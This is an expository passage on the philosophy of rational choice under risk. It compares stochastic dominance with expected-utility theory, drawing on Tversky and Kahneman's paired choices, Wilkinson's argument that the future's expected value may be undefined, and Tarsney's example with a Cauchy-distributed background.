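Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, objects that it is absurd to call one decision rationally better than another only when it dominates. The objection is strongest for prospects with equal means and different distributions, which stay unranked under any background risk. The theory therefore permits both accepting and declining a bet with an even chance of winning or losing a fortune. A defender can reply that this is a matter of taste and that expected-utility theory also permits either choice.

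Expected-utility theory requires a person to use the same utility function throughout, but dominance alone imposes no such requirement. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of simultaneous choices, each of the two popular choices is permissible on its own without background risk, but together they form a dominated combination. An agent who compares whole combinations will avoid this mistake, but one who faces the choices one after another, and finds each option permissible when it comes, may not. Someone who foresees both choices and maximises the expected utility of the final total never ends up with the dominated combination.

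This is a good reason to include more than dominance in a theory of rational choice, at least for agents with modest background risk, but it doesn't determine which utility function to add.

### Keeping dominance in reserve

Sempere prefers to compare expected values when they are finite and to use dominance only when they are infinite or undefined. The two methods don't conflict, because a dominating option never has the lower expected value when both are finite.

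The backup may be used more often than its name suggests. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for the value of humanity's future that has no expected value. It might resemble the Pasadena game or a *Cauchy distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that its mean is undefined. If so, a theory that ranks options only by the expected total can never rank one real option above another, because adding two saved lives to an undefined mean leaves it undefined.

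Dominance can still rank options when the background uncertainty has a Cauchy distribution, because the density falls slowly in the tails. Tarsney repeats his example with a Cauchy background that also puts 95% of the probability within 500 lives of the centre. The act that risks one death to save two people dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2597, which is close to 0.25, the point above which the act's own expected effect is positive. An agent can therefore have a decisive reason to act even though the expected value of the world is undefined whether or not they act.

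If someone cares about total value and accepts Wilkinson's argument, dominance would decide every choice where it ranks the options, even if they treat it only as a backup to expected utility. Using it as a backup would therefore differ little in practice from treating it as the whole theory. An investor whose possible gains and losses are bounded would never need the backup, because every expected utility is finite.
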